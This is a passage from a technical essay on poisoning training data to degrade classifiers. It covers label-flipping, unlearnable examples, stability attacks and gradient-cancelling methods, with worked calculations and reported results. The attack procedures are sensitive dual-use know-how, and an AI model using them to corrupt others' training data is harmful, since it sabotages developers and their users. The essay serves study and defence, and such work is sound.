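This is much stricter than the limit for random flips, where many kinds of rules can be learned at any flip rate below 1/2. But an error rate of 10% doesn't make most models useless. The same formula gives a limit of one third for an error rate of 50%, so a learner that used its data as well as possible could be quite hard to ruin. Kearns and Li also showed that a rule which disagrees with as few training examples as possible has an error rate below ε if the malicious share is below ε/4 and there is enough data. But finding that rule can take an impractical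 amount of computation, and ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find it.

An attacker with access to a stored dataset can also choose which examples to corrupt, instead of getting a random selection. Theorists call this "nasty" noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this choice makes almost no difference to what can be learned by efficient algorithms that must work for every possible distribution of inputs. When the distribution is fixed, the difference can be arbitrarily large, assuming that a standard kind of cryptography is secure. The proof of this gap uses specially constructed learning tasks, so it may not tell us much about photographs or email.

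The gap is much smaller for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, meaning their output doesn't change when somebody adds the same input once with each label. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at some rate, an efficient algorithm exists that tolerates nasty noise at nearly half that rate. Logistic regression ignores these pairs only at its first step, when the two errors of −0.5 and +0.5 cancel. After that, each pair pulls the prediction for its input back towards one half. Ignoring the pairs isn't always best. Blanc and colleagues point out that a contradictory pair in otherwise error-free data shows that the attacker supplied at least one of the two examples.

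### Label flipping as an availability attack

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes the labels but not the inputs. Vassilev and colleagues write that an availability attack of this kind "may require a large percentage" of poisoned samples. The calculations above suggest that this is because an attacker who knows little about the model has to flip labels more or less at random, and random flips mostly cancel each other out.

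In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) randomly changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in training sets of 8,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of pictures of clothes. The largest loss of accuracy was about 7 percentage points, from 90.1% to 83.0%, for logistic regression on MNIST with 20% of the labels changed. A random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees, never lost as much as one point. Khan and Abusaqer seem to have run each condition only once, so small differences don't mean much. For example, one of the linear models did slightly better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of the labels changed than with 10%.

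Flipping chosen labels can do far more damage than flipping random ones. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) compares several ways of choosing which labels to flip against support vector machines, classifiers that try to place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. In one comparison, four strategies for choosing 20% of the labels raised the error rate to almost 50%, which is chance level with two classes, while random flips hardly reached 30%. Two simpler selection rules did no better than random, so an attacker needs an effective way to choose the labels.

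An attacker who only wants to ruin one class needs to flip far fewer labels. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a classifier of vehicle sounds misclassified 95.7% of trucks as cars after 48 labels, or 0.5% of the training set, were flipped. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the examples, so getting every truck wrong could lower overall accuracy by at most about three points. This is targeted poisoning. An availability attack is harder because the attacker has to damage the common classes too in order to bring down overall accuracy.

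The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls label flipping an effective denial-of-service attack because victims waste computing time before they notice it. But that time is wasted only if the attack does enough damage that the developer discards the model, and randomly flipping a few percent of the labels probably won't.

### Choosing new flips at every training step

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who can change labels throughout training. Several participants supply data, and a server averages the resulting gradients. The attacker controls a fraction k of the examples in each round and may flip up to a fraction b of their labels, so at most k·b of the labels in a round are flipped. The attacker can't change the inputs, add or delete examples, or send false gradients.

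In exchange, the attacker knows a great deal. Before each round, they see the model's current parameters and gradients. They then do roughly what the five-point example did by hand:

1. For each example under their control, they find the wrong label that would turn the average gradient furthest from its honest direction.
2. They rank the examples by how much damage this flip would do.
3. They flip the most damaging ones until the budget runs out.

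El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that this is the best choice for a single step when the model is a multi-class version of logistic regression and the server uses a plain average. It may not be the best choice over a whole training run, because a flip that does less harm now might do more later.

They tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with this simple model and a small two-layer neural network, training for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and averaging the results of six runs. Flipping the labels chosen by the attack consistently did more damage than flipping the same number at random. They report that changing 5% of the labels could reduce accuracy or make training unstable.

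For the same share of flipped labels overall (k·b), controlling more examples helped the attacker more than flipping a larger fraction of them. With k = 50% and b = 10%, for example, the attacker flips 5% of all labels and can choose the most damaging tenth of the examples it controls. With k = 5% and b = 100%, it also flips 5% but has to flip every label it controls.

The attack also worked against two forms of robust aggregation, in which the server replaces the average with a median or discards the highest and lowest 10% of values. It did almost as much damage there as a known gradient attack. The comparison slightly favors label flipping, however, because it matches the share of flipped labels with the share of malicious participants, and an attacker who flips 5% of the labels may have access to far more than 5% of the data. The attacker's gradients were on average at most 3% larger than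 honest ones, so a limit on gradient size would hardly affect them.

These results are consistent with the case of the 100 copies, where the wrong labels stayed the same and so training had a fixed loss to minimise. When the attacker picks new labels to flip each round, the loss keeps changing in response to the model, and there may be no point where training can settle.

An attacker who poisons a dataset only once can't do this. The experiments also gave the attacker a new random selection of examples in each epoch. Even with k = 5%, an example has only about a 1 in 28,000 chance of never being selected in 200 epochs, so the attacker can reach almost the entire dataset.

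El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest some realistic ways an attacker could gain access to labels, such as through a compromised labelling tool, an insider at a data provider or a group of crowdworkers. Most of these attackers could change labels but wouldn't see the model's parameters during training. They could use a substitute model, trained on their own share of the data, to choose which labels to flip, but El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi expect this to be less effective and report no experiments with it.

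## What a chaotic decision boundary is and when one forms

People sometimes say that bad training data gives a model a "chaotic" decision boundary. The phrase could mean at least three things, which do different amounts of harm and need different defences.

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the correct label is 0 below 5 and 1 above it. A good classifier changes its prediction once, at 5.

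- A displaced boundary is in the wrong place as a whole. A classifier that switches at 7 gets every input between 5 and 7 wrong, or 20% of all inputs.
- A fragmented boundary consists of many small pieces around individual noisy training points. The classifier still switches at 5, but it also answers 1 between 1.9 and 2.1, because a training example at 2 had the wrong label. Ten such regions would also make 20% of inputs wrong.
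- A boundary that follows a planted cue depends on something the attacker added to the training inputs. For example, the attacker might attach a second number to each input, 0.1 for label 1 and −0.1 for label 0. The classifier can then get every training example right from the second number alone. Ordinary inputs don't have this number, so the classifier may do no better on them than chance.

Only the fragmented boundary really fits the word "chaotic". (Attackers can also compute poison that displaces a boundary on purpose, which the next section covers.)

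An image is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so nobody can look at a network's whole decision boundary. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) instead examines the plane through three randomly chosen images. The network classifies 2,500 evenly spaced points on this plane, and the paper counts the connected regions in which every point gets the same class. The measure is the average count over 500 planes.

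Fragmentation measured this way follows a pattern called double descent. As networks get larger, their test error falls, rises to a peak around the size at which they can just fit all their training data, and then falls again. According to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), earlier experiments found that more label noise makes this peak higher. A network barely large enough to memorise its wrong labels is therefore probably at the greatest risk of fragmentation, and a much larger one may have a smoother decision boundary.

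### Memorising wrong labels

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks could fit their training images even when every label was random. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the networks must have memorised them. Each wrong label in an otherwise good dataset may therefore create a small region of wrong answers.

Networks take time to memorise wrong labels, however. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) selected a quarter or half of the labels in CIFAR-10 for random replacement, then trained an 18-layer network on the data. After 50 epochs, the network gave the assigned wrong label for only 7–11% of the mislabelled images they checked, and still gave the original label for 71–79%. A developer who stopped training at that point would have avoided most of the memorisation.

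The simplest model that memorises everything is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. Suppose the two classes are far apart, so that an input's closest neighbours all belong to its own class. If somebody flips 20% of the labels at random, the classifier is wrong whenever the closest neighbour has a flipped label, so its error rate is 20%.

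Taking a vote among the three closest neighbours helps a lot. The vote is wrong only if at least two of the three labels are wrong:

3 · 0.2² · 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The error rate is now 10.4%. It is 5.8% with five neighbours and 1.2% with eleven. The training data is the same in each case, so the damage depends heavily on how closely the model follows individual examples.

More data doesn't help the classifier that uses one neighbour. With 100 training examples, it has about 20 wrong regions. With 10,000, it has about 2,000, each roughly a hundredth of the size, so they still cover about 20% of the inputs.

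### Is it harmless to fit the noise?

A model that fits noisy data perfectly sometimes does well on new data, contrary to what statisticians long expected. Researchers call this benign overfitting. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) describes a common classification with two other categories. Overfitting is tempered if the error stays above the best possible level but under control, as in the nearest-neighbour example, and catastrophic if the noise ruins the model.

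A classifier could fit every wrong label in its training data and still have a test accuracy of 100%. As Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) point out in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, it could give the correct answer everywhere except at the exact inputs that had wrong labels in training, and a new input would almost never coincide with one of these.

Real models usually can't confine their mistakes to single points. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a result that certain two-layer networks overfit benignly when the number of input dimensions exceeds roughly n² · log n, where n is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples would need inputs with about 7 million numbers each. CIFAR-10 is far below this threshold, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each.

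Their own theorem covers functions in a fixed number of dimensions that fit every noisy example and are nearly as smooth as the data allows. Many of the noisy examples are some distance from any other example, and a smooth function can't return to the correct value immediately after passing through one of them. It is therefore wrong in a small neighbourhood around each, and these errors don't vanish however much data there is. The theorem doesn't directly apply to image classifiers, because it is about predicting numbers and assumes a particular range of smoothness, but these small regions of error are much like those created by a fragmented boundary.

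### Accurate but easy to fool

Even if the wrong regions take up little space, there may be one close to almost every input. In the nearest-neighbour example, suppose someone can alter an input just enough to make any one of m nearby training examples its closest neighbour. The chance that at least one of them has a wrong label is:

1 − 0.8^m

This is 20% for m = 1, 67% for m = 5, 89% for m = 10 and 99% for m = 20. Doubling the training data roughly doubles m, so the classifier becomes easier to fool while its ordinary error rate stays at 20%.

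Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a similar result for methods that predict numbers. A method that fits noisy data exactly can have an ordinary error that falls as fast as any other method's, but it can't be as robust to small input changes as the best methods that don't fit the data exactly. Additional data can also cause harm, which they call the "curse of sample size".

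For classifiers, Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove that any model which fits all of its noisy labels is vulnerable once it has enough training examples. Let p be the flip rate, r the largest change that the attacker can make to an input, and N the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover all possible inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker can cause errors on at least a quarter of inputs if the number of examples is at least:

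(8N / p) · ln(2N / δ)

For inputs between 0 and 1, with r = 0.1, N is 10. If p = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, about 2,400 examples are enough. But N grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For MNIST's 784-pixel images and r = 0.2, the theorem requires more than 10^500 examples, while experiments show the effect with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal prove that a much better guarantee is impossible without further assumptions. They think the gap between the theorem and the experiments comes from the kinds of boundaries that networks tend to learn.

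They also found that random label noise is nearly as harmful to robustness as the worst label poisoning at the same rate, given slightly more data and slightly larger input changes. For accuracy, by contrast, carefully chosen flips can do much more damage than random ones. In their experiments, real labelling mistakes by humans harmed robustness less than random noise did.

This kind of damage may not be enough for an availability attacker, though, because the model can remain useful on inputs nobody has tampered with, as it can after deferred poisoning.

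### Planting a false cue

Unlearnable examples can reduce accuracy much more. To make them, someone slightly changes every training image, typically by at most 8/255 of each pixel's range, and leaves the labels correct. The images look normal to people, but the changes form an easily learned pattern that correlates with the label. A model that learns this pattern can predict the training labels while learning little about what cats and dogs look like.

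In logistic regression, for example, once the model can predict the training labels from the cue, its errors are close to zero, and so are the gradients it would need to learn anything else. Training converges on a model that has excellent training accuracy but fails on clean images.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Your Data Unavailable To Deep Learning?*, tested how simple these patterns are. They trained a linear model to predict labels from the changes made by four existing attacks, without the images underneath. It got more than 90% right for each attack, compared with 50% when trained on the clean images. They then added artificial noise that a linear model could easily separate by class, which reduced an 18-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.7% to 13.5%. The noise took less than three seconds to generate, while one of the earlier attacks took about an hour.

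An easy linear pattern is therefore sufficient for an attack but not necessary. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) notes that an attack called autoregressive noise also works, even though a linear model fits the altered images hardly better than clean ones.

Some cues point to the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered training images so that an already trained network would misclassify them, but kept the original labels. For example, they altered a picture of a dog so that the network would mistake it for a cat, and kept the label "dog". A new network trained on these images learned to associate catlike details with dogs, and then classified clean pictures of cats as dogs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6.25%, below the chance level of 10%.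 Random noise of the same size only reduced accuracy to 90.5%.

The network got 99.99% of the altered training images right but only 6.2% of the same images without the alterations. When Fowl and colleagues relabeled the altered images with the classes the original network had assigned them, test accuracy rose to 75.7%. This is good evidence that the alterations contained useful information about the wrong class rather than simply making the images unreadable.

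### What happens when some images are clean

These attacks mostly stop working if the developer has some clean data. Yu and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of clean CIFAR-10 images and images with their artificial noise, and compared them with networks trained on the clean part alone:

| Share of images altered (λ) | Accuracy, clean part alone | Accuracy, whole mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
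| 50% | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| 100% | – | 13.5% |

The model can't use the cue to predict the labels of the clean images, so it keeps making errors on them until it learns their real content. Yu and colleagues still describe the attack as effective, because the altered images add almost nothing to what the model learns from the clean ones. That makes sense if the aim is to stop others from benefiting from the data, but an attack meant to ruin the model has failed if it leaves the model with 85.7% accuracy.

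*Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) presents an attack for training data in which only some images are altered. The attack doesn't plant a cue in these images but alters them so that training moves the model's parameters towards those of a deliberately bad model. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 images were altered, this attack reduced accuracy to about 60%, while seven earlier attacks left it at 86% to 94%. When 40% were altered, this attack reduced accuracy to 72%.

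That is a big improvement for the attacker, but it required changes of up to 25/255 per pixel, about three times the usual limit. At 8/255, accuracy was still 91% with 80% of the images altered. Developers who collect data from several sources also have a simple defence, which is to train a separate model on each source and discard any source whose model does badly on clean images. Yu and Sakuma found this detected the poisoned source every time.

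### Poison as protection

In much of this research, the "attacker" is the person whose data somebody else has taken. Photographers or social media users, for example, might want to share pictures without letting companies train models on them. Fowl and colleagues suggest that social media companies could alter users' images before publishing them, to protect privacy and to keep competitors from using the data.

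In a face-recognition experiment, Yu and colleagues altered the training photographs of 50 people out of 10,575. The resulting model recognised those 50 people 13.6% of the time and the others more than 80% of the time. Making a model fail on a few people is a much more realistic aim than ruining the whole model, since people often control most pictures of themselves but rarely most of a training set.

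The protection may not last, because developers can choose a different training method after the owner has published the images. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, found that most existing protection methods failed against self-supervised learning, in which a model first learns from unlabelled images. For example, it may learn to recognise that two differently cropped and coloured versions come from the same picture. Such a model tends to ignore cues that cropping or recolouring destroys.

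Hapuarachchi and Xiong reviewed the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack, a well-known protection method. It uses a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks learn, so the data owner doesn't need to know which network a developer will use. On CIFAR-10, different research groups found that it reduced accuracy to 11%, 33% and 55%, the last with a network already trained on other data. Converting the images to greyscale or compressing them weakens the protection. In one experiment described in the review, finding and removing the linear pattern raised accuracy from 41% to 82%.

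### Adversarial training and the stability attack

The main defense against planted cues is adversarial training. For each training image, the developer searches for the small change that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model on the changed image. If the developer's change can be as large as the attacker's, it can cancel the cue, so the model can't rely on that cue.

Adversarial training restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 83% against Fowl and colleagues' attack. Hapuarachchi and Xiong got a similar result for the tangent-kernel attack, 83.4% compared with about 85% for adversarial training on clean data. Some newer attacks resist adversarial training better. Accuracy was only 51.1% against one designed to resist it, and 12.2% against One-Pixel Shortcut, which changes a single pixel, probably by much more than the 4/255 that the defence allowed for.

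Adversarial training can also prevent some fragmentation. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained models failed to fit some mislabelled images in standard datasets, but also some unusual images with correct labels. The latter failure helps explain why the method reduces ordinary accuracy. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76% to 48% for a 50-layer network on clean ImageNet data. That is a large loss for a developer who only suspects poisoning, and the method's repeated searches also take a lot of computation.

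Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* Their "stability attack" strengthens features that predict the correct label but are easily disrupted, so an adversarially trained model stays accurate on ordinary images but becomes easier to fool.

In a simplified setting, each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose each weak feature points towards the correct class with an average strength of 0.1, and the defence trains the model against changes of up to 0.2 to each feature. On clean data, the worst change turns 0.1 into −0.1, so the model learns to ignore the weak features. If the attacker adds 0.2 to each weak feature in the training data, its average strength becomes 0.3. The worst change then leaves 0.1, so the model learns to use the weak features. In ordinary inputs, their average strength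 is still 0.1, so anyone who can change each feature by 0.2 after training can make all the weak features point to the wrong class. With 300 weak features and moderate noise, the model's accuracy on inputs changed this way is below 1%.

The effect on CIFAR-10 was smaller but still substantial. Tao and colleagues used adversarial training that allowed changes of up to 8/255:

| Training data and defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on deliberately altered images |
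|---|---|---|
| Clean data, 8/255 | 82.2% | 50.6% |
| Poisoned data, 8/255 | 88.1% | 37.6% |
| Poisoned data, 14/255 | 80.0% | 52.9% |

The poison made the model score better on an ordinary test, so a developer would notice the problem only by testing it on deliberately altered images. Like deferred poisoning, the stability attack makes a model unusable only for uses that need robustness. The attack is a reason not to rely on adversarial training for robustness, though adversarial training can still recover accuracy.

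The developer can counter the poison by allowing larger changes during training. Tao and colleagues prove that a limit twice the attacker's is always enough, and in the simplified example 0.3 is enough. In practice, the developer doesn't know how large the attacker's changes were, and trying several limits means repeating a training run that already takes a lot of computation.

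## Poison computed to produce a bad model

An attacker with enough knowledge and computing power can treat poisoning as an optimisation problem and compute the training examples that do the most damage, instead of using a fixed method such as flipping labels or planting cues. Most of these attacks add a few percent of poisoned data to a clean training set, and the attacker finishes computing that data before the victim starts training.

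### A problem inside a problem

The attacker controls only some of the training examples, so the attacker's problem has the victim's problem inside it:

choose the poison P to maximise the loss of w* on clean validation data,

where w* minimises the training loss on the clean data plus P

Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation. The validation data stands in for the test data, which the attacker normally doesn't have. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, compare bilevel optimisation to a Stackelberg game in economics, where a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best reply.

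To improve the poison gradually, the attacker needs to know how the finished model would change if a poisoned example moved a little. In simple cases, the attacker can calculate this exactly. Suppose the model is a single number w, and training minimises half the sum of its squared distances to the training points. The best w is then the mean of those points, so with 99 clean points and one poisoned point, moving the poisoned point up by 1 moves w up by 0.01.

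A general formula gives the same answer. The curvature of this loss is 100, because each of the 100 points contributes 1. Moving the poisoned point by 1 changes the slope of the loss by −1, so the minimum has to shift by 1/100 to bring the slope back to zero. With many parameters, the curvature is a large table of numbers (a matrix), which the attacker has to invert instead of dividing by 100.

### One point against a support vector machine

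*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied this idea to a classifier whose training problem has a well-defined solution. A support vector machine leaves a margin on each side of its boundary. Each training point lies safely beyond the margin, lies exactly on its edge, or violates it by being inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Points beyond the margin have no influence on the boundary. Points that violate the margin all have the same fixed influence, so only the influence of the points on the edge can vary.

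As long as no point changes group, the best boundary satisfies a set of equations that the attacker can solve exactly. The solution shows how the boundary changes when the poisoned point moves.

The attack starts by copying a training example and flipping its label. It then moves the copy a small step in the direction that most increases the validation loss, updates the support vector machine, and repeats until the loss stops rising. The steps must be small because a large one could move points between groups.

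The inner problem is easy here, but the outer problem is hard because the validation loss has many peaks. The attack finds a good peak, but not necessarily the highest. It can also get stuck if the poison point starts too close to the boundary of the class whose label it carries, because the point may end up beyond the margin, where it has no influence.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than flipping its label did on its own. The attack also gradually straightened the lower half of a 7 labeled "1", making it look more like a real 1.

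One image did a lot of damage, but the training set had only 100 images, and the results varied a good deal between random samples. Lu and colleagues later repeated the attack on 1s and 7s with larger training sets. The attack became less effective as the sets grew, even though they kept the poison at 3% of the clean data.

### Why deep networks are harder

The formula for how the minimum shifts is exact when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that researchers also use the formula for deep networks, where it is not guaranteed to be correct. Training a deep network can end at many different points, depending on the starting parameters and the order of the training data.

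The size of the curvature matrix is also a problem. ResNet-18, the 18-layer image network used in many of these experiments, has about 11 million parameters, so its matrix has more than 100 trillion entries. The attacker could instead trace the effect of the poison back through every training step, but doing this directly would require storing terabytes of intermediate results, even for a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

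The 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues, called total gradient descent ascent, approximates the formula without writing out the matrix. It alternates between one step that improves the poison and, typically, 20 steps that train a copy of the victim's model. The attack leaves the images' labels unchanged and uses a separate network to turn clean images into poisoned ones, so it can produce thousands of them together, whereas earlier methods computed them one at a time.

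This attack was much faster than an earlier method that traced the training steps backwards, but it was still slow. Against a small convolutional network on MNIST, it took 75 hours, compared with 2,153 hours (about 90 days) for the earlier method. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, it lowered the network's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, while the earlier method lowered it by only 0.09. Against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the new attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors and lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, from 95.0% to 89.4%.

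### Starting from the bad model

In 2023, Lu and colleagues reversed the problem. Instead of asking which model a given set of poison would produce, they picked a bad model and looked for poison that would produce it. They refined an earlier attack on simpler classifiers and called their version gradient cancelling. It has four steps:

1. Choose bad parameters w. In most of their experiments, these came from corrupting a trained model's parameters directly.
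2. Compute g(clean), the average gradient of the clean data at w. It is normally far from zero, because training on clean data would move the parameters away from w.
3. Start with a random sample of clean examples as the poison, and adjust their inputs until their average gradient at w cancels that of the clean data.
4. Add the poison to the clean data and train a new model from scratch to see what happens.

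In symbols, with ε as the amount of poison relative to the clean data, the third step looks for poison such that:

g(clean) + ε · g(poison) = 0

If training reaches the bad parameters w, it stays there because the average gradient is zero. These parameters don't change while the attacker adjusts the poison, so the attacker doesn't need to retrain the model after each adjustment.

This approach can fail because a zero gradient only makes w a possible endpoint of training. Logistic regression on data that no boundary can separate normally has just one such endpoint, so training with a suitable step size will reach it. Training a deep network may end at a different one.

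### How much poison a bad model needs

Lu and colleagues call a set of parameters "poisoning reachable" for a given amount of poison if some poisoned data makes the average gradient zero at those parameters. For logistic regression, they derived a minimum amount of poison below which no data can make that gradient zero.

The derivation is short. Write the two labels as −1 and +1, and treat the bias as one more weight whose input is always 1. For a training example with input x and label y, let t = y · (w · x). This is positive when the bad model agrees with the label, and larger when the model is more confident. The example's gradient is:

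g = −y · x / (1 + e^t)

Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of w and adding up the results gives ⟨w, g⟩ = −t / (1 + e^t). For the clean data, the average of this quantity measures how fast the loss would rise if every weight grew in proportion. It is positive for a model that is confidently wrong. The poison has to cancel it, so the poison needs examples for which t / (1 + e^t) is large:

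| t | Probability the bad model gives the poisoned label | t / (1 + e^t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.189 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.269 |
| 1.28 | 78% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.238 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.072 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |

The value never exceeds 0.278. A larger input doesn't help, because the bad model becomes so confident about the example's label that the error almost disappears. The opposite label would make the error large, but the example would then pull the weights towards zero, the wrong direction for the attacker.

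The best that the poison can do is therefore ε · 0.278, and this has to be at least as large as the contribution of the clean data:

ε ≥ ⟨w, g(clean)⟩ / 0.278

For example, if ⟨w, g(clean)⟩ is 0.1, ε must be at least 0.36, so the attacker needs about 36 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, or 26% of the mixture.

The theory worked well when Lu and colleagues tested it on a simple two-dimensional dataset. They chose many target models, each of which got every example wrong. Gradient cancelling reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% when the amount of poison was above the target's threshold, but not when it was below.

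### The threshold isn't a limit on damage

This result applies only to one exact set of parameters. Other parameters that are just as bad may be easier to reach, so a small amount of poison may still do a lot of harm.

The five points on a line from earlier show the difference. Suppose an attacker wants to reverse the trained classifier, giving it a weight of −0.8 and a bias of 0.1, so that it misclassifies all five. Here ⟨w, g(clean)⟩ is 1.09, so the attacker needs at least 3.9 poisoned points per clean point, or 20 in total.

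A classifier with a weight of −0.4 and a bias of 0.05 gives exactly the same wrong answers with less confidence, and the minimum falls to nine points. With a weight of −0.08 and a bias of 0.01, it falls to two. In this case two points really are enough. If both have the label 1 and lie near x = −5.1 and x = −31.3, training with a small step size ends at a classifier that gets all five clean points wrong. (The clean points only run from −2 to 3, so a simple check for extreme values would catch the poison.)

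Lu and colleagues found the same effect on MNIST. When they halved the target parameters for logistic regression, the damage from 3% poison rose from 23 to 44 percentage points.

Poison can also do most of the intended damage without reaching the target. The original target for logistic regression on MNIST would have lowered accuracy by 71 points, and the paper gave the threshold for reaching it as 115% poison relative to the clean data. With only 10% poison, accuracy still fell by 64 points. The paper calculated the threshold with the two-class formula because it predicted the results better. For ten classes, the constant in the proven limit is about 1.10 instead of 0.278, which lowers the threshold to about 29%, still well above 10%. For neural networks, too, exceeding the threshold is necessary but may not be enough to reach the target.

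### Why least squares has no threshold

Least-squares regression predicts a number, such as a house price, and its loss is half the squared difference between the prediction w · x and the value y given in the training data. The gradient for an example is (w · x − y) · x. The attacker can make the error w · x − y as large as they like by choosing an extreme y, so a single poisoned example can cancel the gradient of any amount of clean data.

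Suppose 100 clean points all have the value 0, and the model is again their mean. The attacker can move it to 1 by adding a single point with the value 101. With 10,000 clean points, the value would have to be 10,001. The smaller the share of poison in the data, the more extreme it has to be. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran gradient cancelling on least-squares regression. The attack reached its target with every amount of poison they tried, but the poisoned points lay further from the clean data when there were fewer of them.

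If the victim accepts only data values within a certain range, the attacker can again reach only a limited set of outcomes. The difference between the two kinds of model is therefore largest when nobody checks the data.

### What gradient cancelling achieved

Lu and colleagues compared gradient cancelling with their own attack from the year before, adding the same amount of poison and training every model from scratch. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack cost:

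| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Earlier attack, ε = 3% | Gradient cancelling, ε = 3% | Gradient cancelling, ε = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 2.8 | 23.0 | 67.0 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.1 | 9.6 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 13.7 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 4.4 | 13.2 | 20.2 |

Gradient cancelling did much more damage in every case, but the poisoned models were still far more accurate than random guessing, which gets 10% right. With 3% poison, logistic regression got 69% of the digits right and ResNet-18 got 81% of the photographs right. A developer who expected 95% would probably reject the ResNet-18 model, so the attack might still make it unusable.

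The choice of targets partly explains why the attack didn't damage the networks more. A more damaging target generally has a higher threshold, so Lu and colleagues chose moderately bad ones for the networks. Even if the attack had reproduced the ResNet-18 target perfectly, accuracy would have fallen by only 21.7 points.

The figures also depend on poison that no ordinary image file could contain, because the attack could use pixel values outside the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to that range, the damage to logistic regression at 3% fell by half, to 11.3 points, and the damage to the small convolutional network fell from 9.6 to 5.9.

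### Natural resistance or weak attacks?

When an attack lowers a network's accuracy by only one percentage point, the reason may be that deep networks naturally resist this kind of poison, or that the attackers haven't found effective poison yet.

In 2022, Lu and colleagues found that, on MNIST, their attack did less damage to neural networks than to logistic regression, and they concluded that neural networks are generally more robust. The experiments with random labels also suggest this, as does the finding that some attacks weaken when the training set grows.

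A year later, gradient cancelling showed that much of the apparent resistance came from weak attacks, since the same amount of poison could do several times the damage. It still damaged logistic regression more than it damaged the networks, but this comparison isn't very informative because the attack was meant to produce a far worse model for logistic regression than for the networks.

Engstrom and colleagues then returned to the original two-level problem and worked on it directly. Their method computes exactly how the validation loss would change if each poisoned pixel changed, by tracing the effect back through the whole training run. To save memory, it stores only a few snapshots of the model and retrains from the nearest one whenever it needs a state in between. For a run of 1,024 steps, it could keep roughly 20 snapshots instead of 1,024, but would need about six times as much training.

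In ordinary training, a tiny change to the data can have erratic effects on the finished model, so even exact gradients were often infinite or useless as a guide. Engstrom and colleagues therefore adjusted the network to respond more smoothly to changes in the data, for example by scaling down its final outputs. The adjustments reduced accuracy only slightly.

The researchers replaced 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) with poisoned ones. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. Every poisoned image had to have valid pixel values, and under the same requirement, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one point. The researchers say this requirement explains why their figure for gradient cancelling is so much lower than the one from 2023.

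This is the best evidence that earlier attacks were weak, because the poison consisted of valid images and still did a lot of damage. But the attack had the advantage of being able to change labels as well as images, which gradient cancelling didn't do in the 2023 experiments. It also replaced clean images instead of adding to them, but this probably matters little, because when Lu and colleagues replaced random images, the damage to each of their MNIST models rose by less than half a point.

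The attacker also had to know how the victim would train, and attackers normally can't choose a network that is convenient to attack. To test whether the attack depended on such a network, Engstrom and colleagues trained a standard version on the same poisoned data. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so about three quarters of the damage carried over.

A smaller experiment suggests that even less poison might be enough if it exploits a weakness in how networks train. Many networks are built from units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for all of the training data, its gradient is zero, so it stops learning and may never recover. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) put a local copy of a network into a state meant to cause this, computed the gradients there, and constructed images that would produce similar gradients. They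 then added 200 of these images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 in MNIST and trained a new network on the shuffled data.

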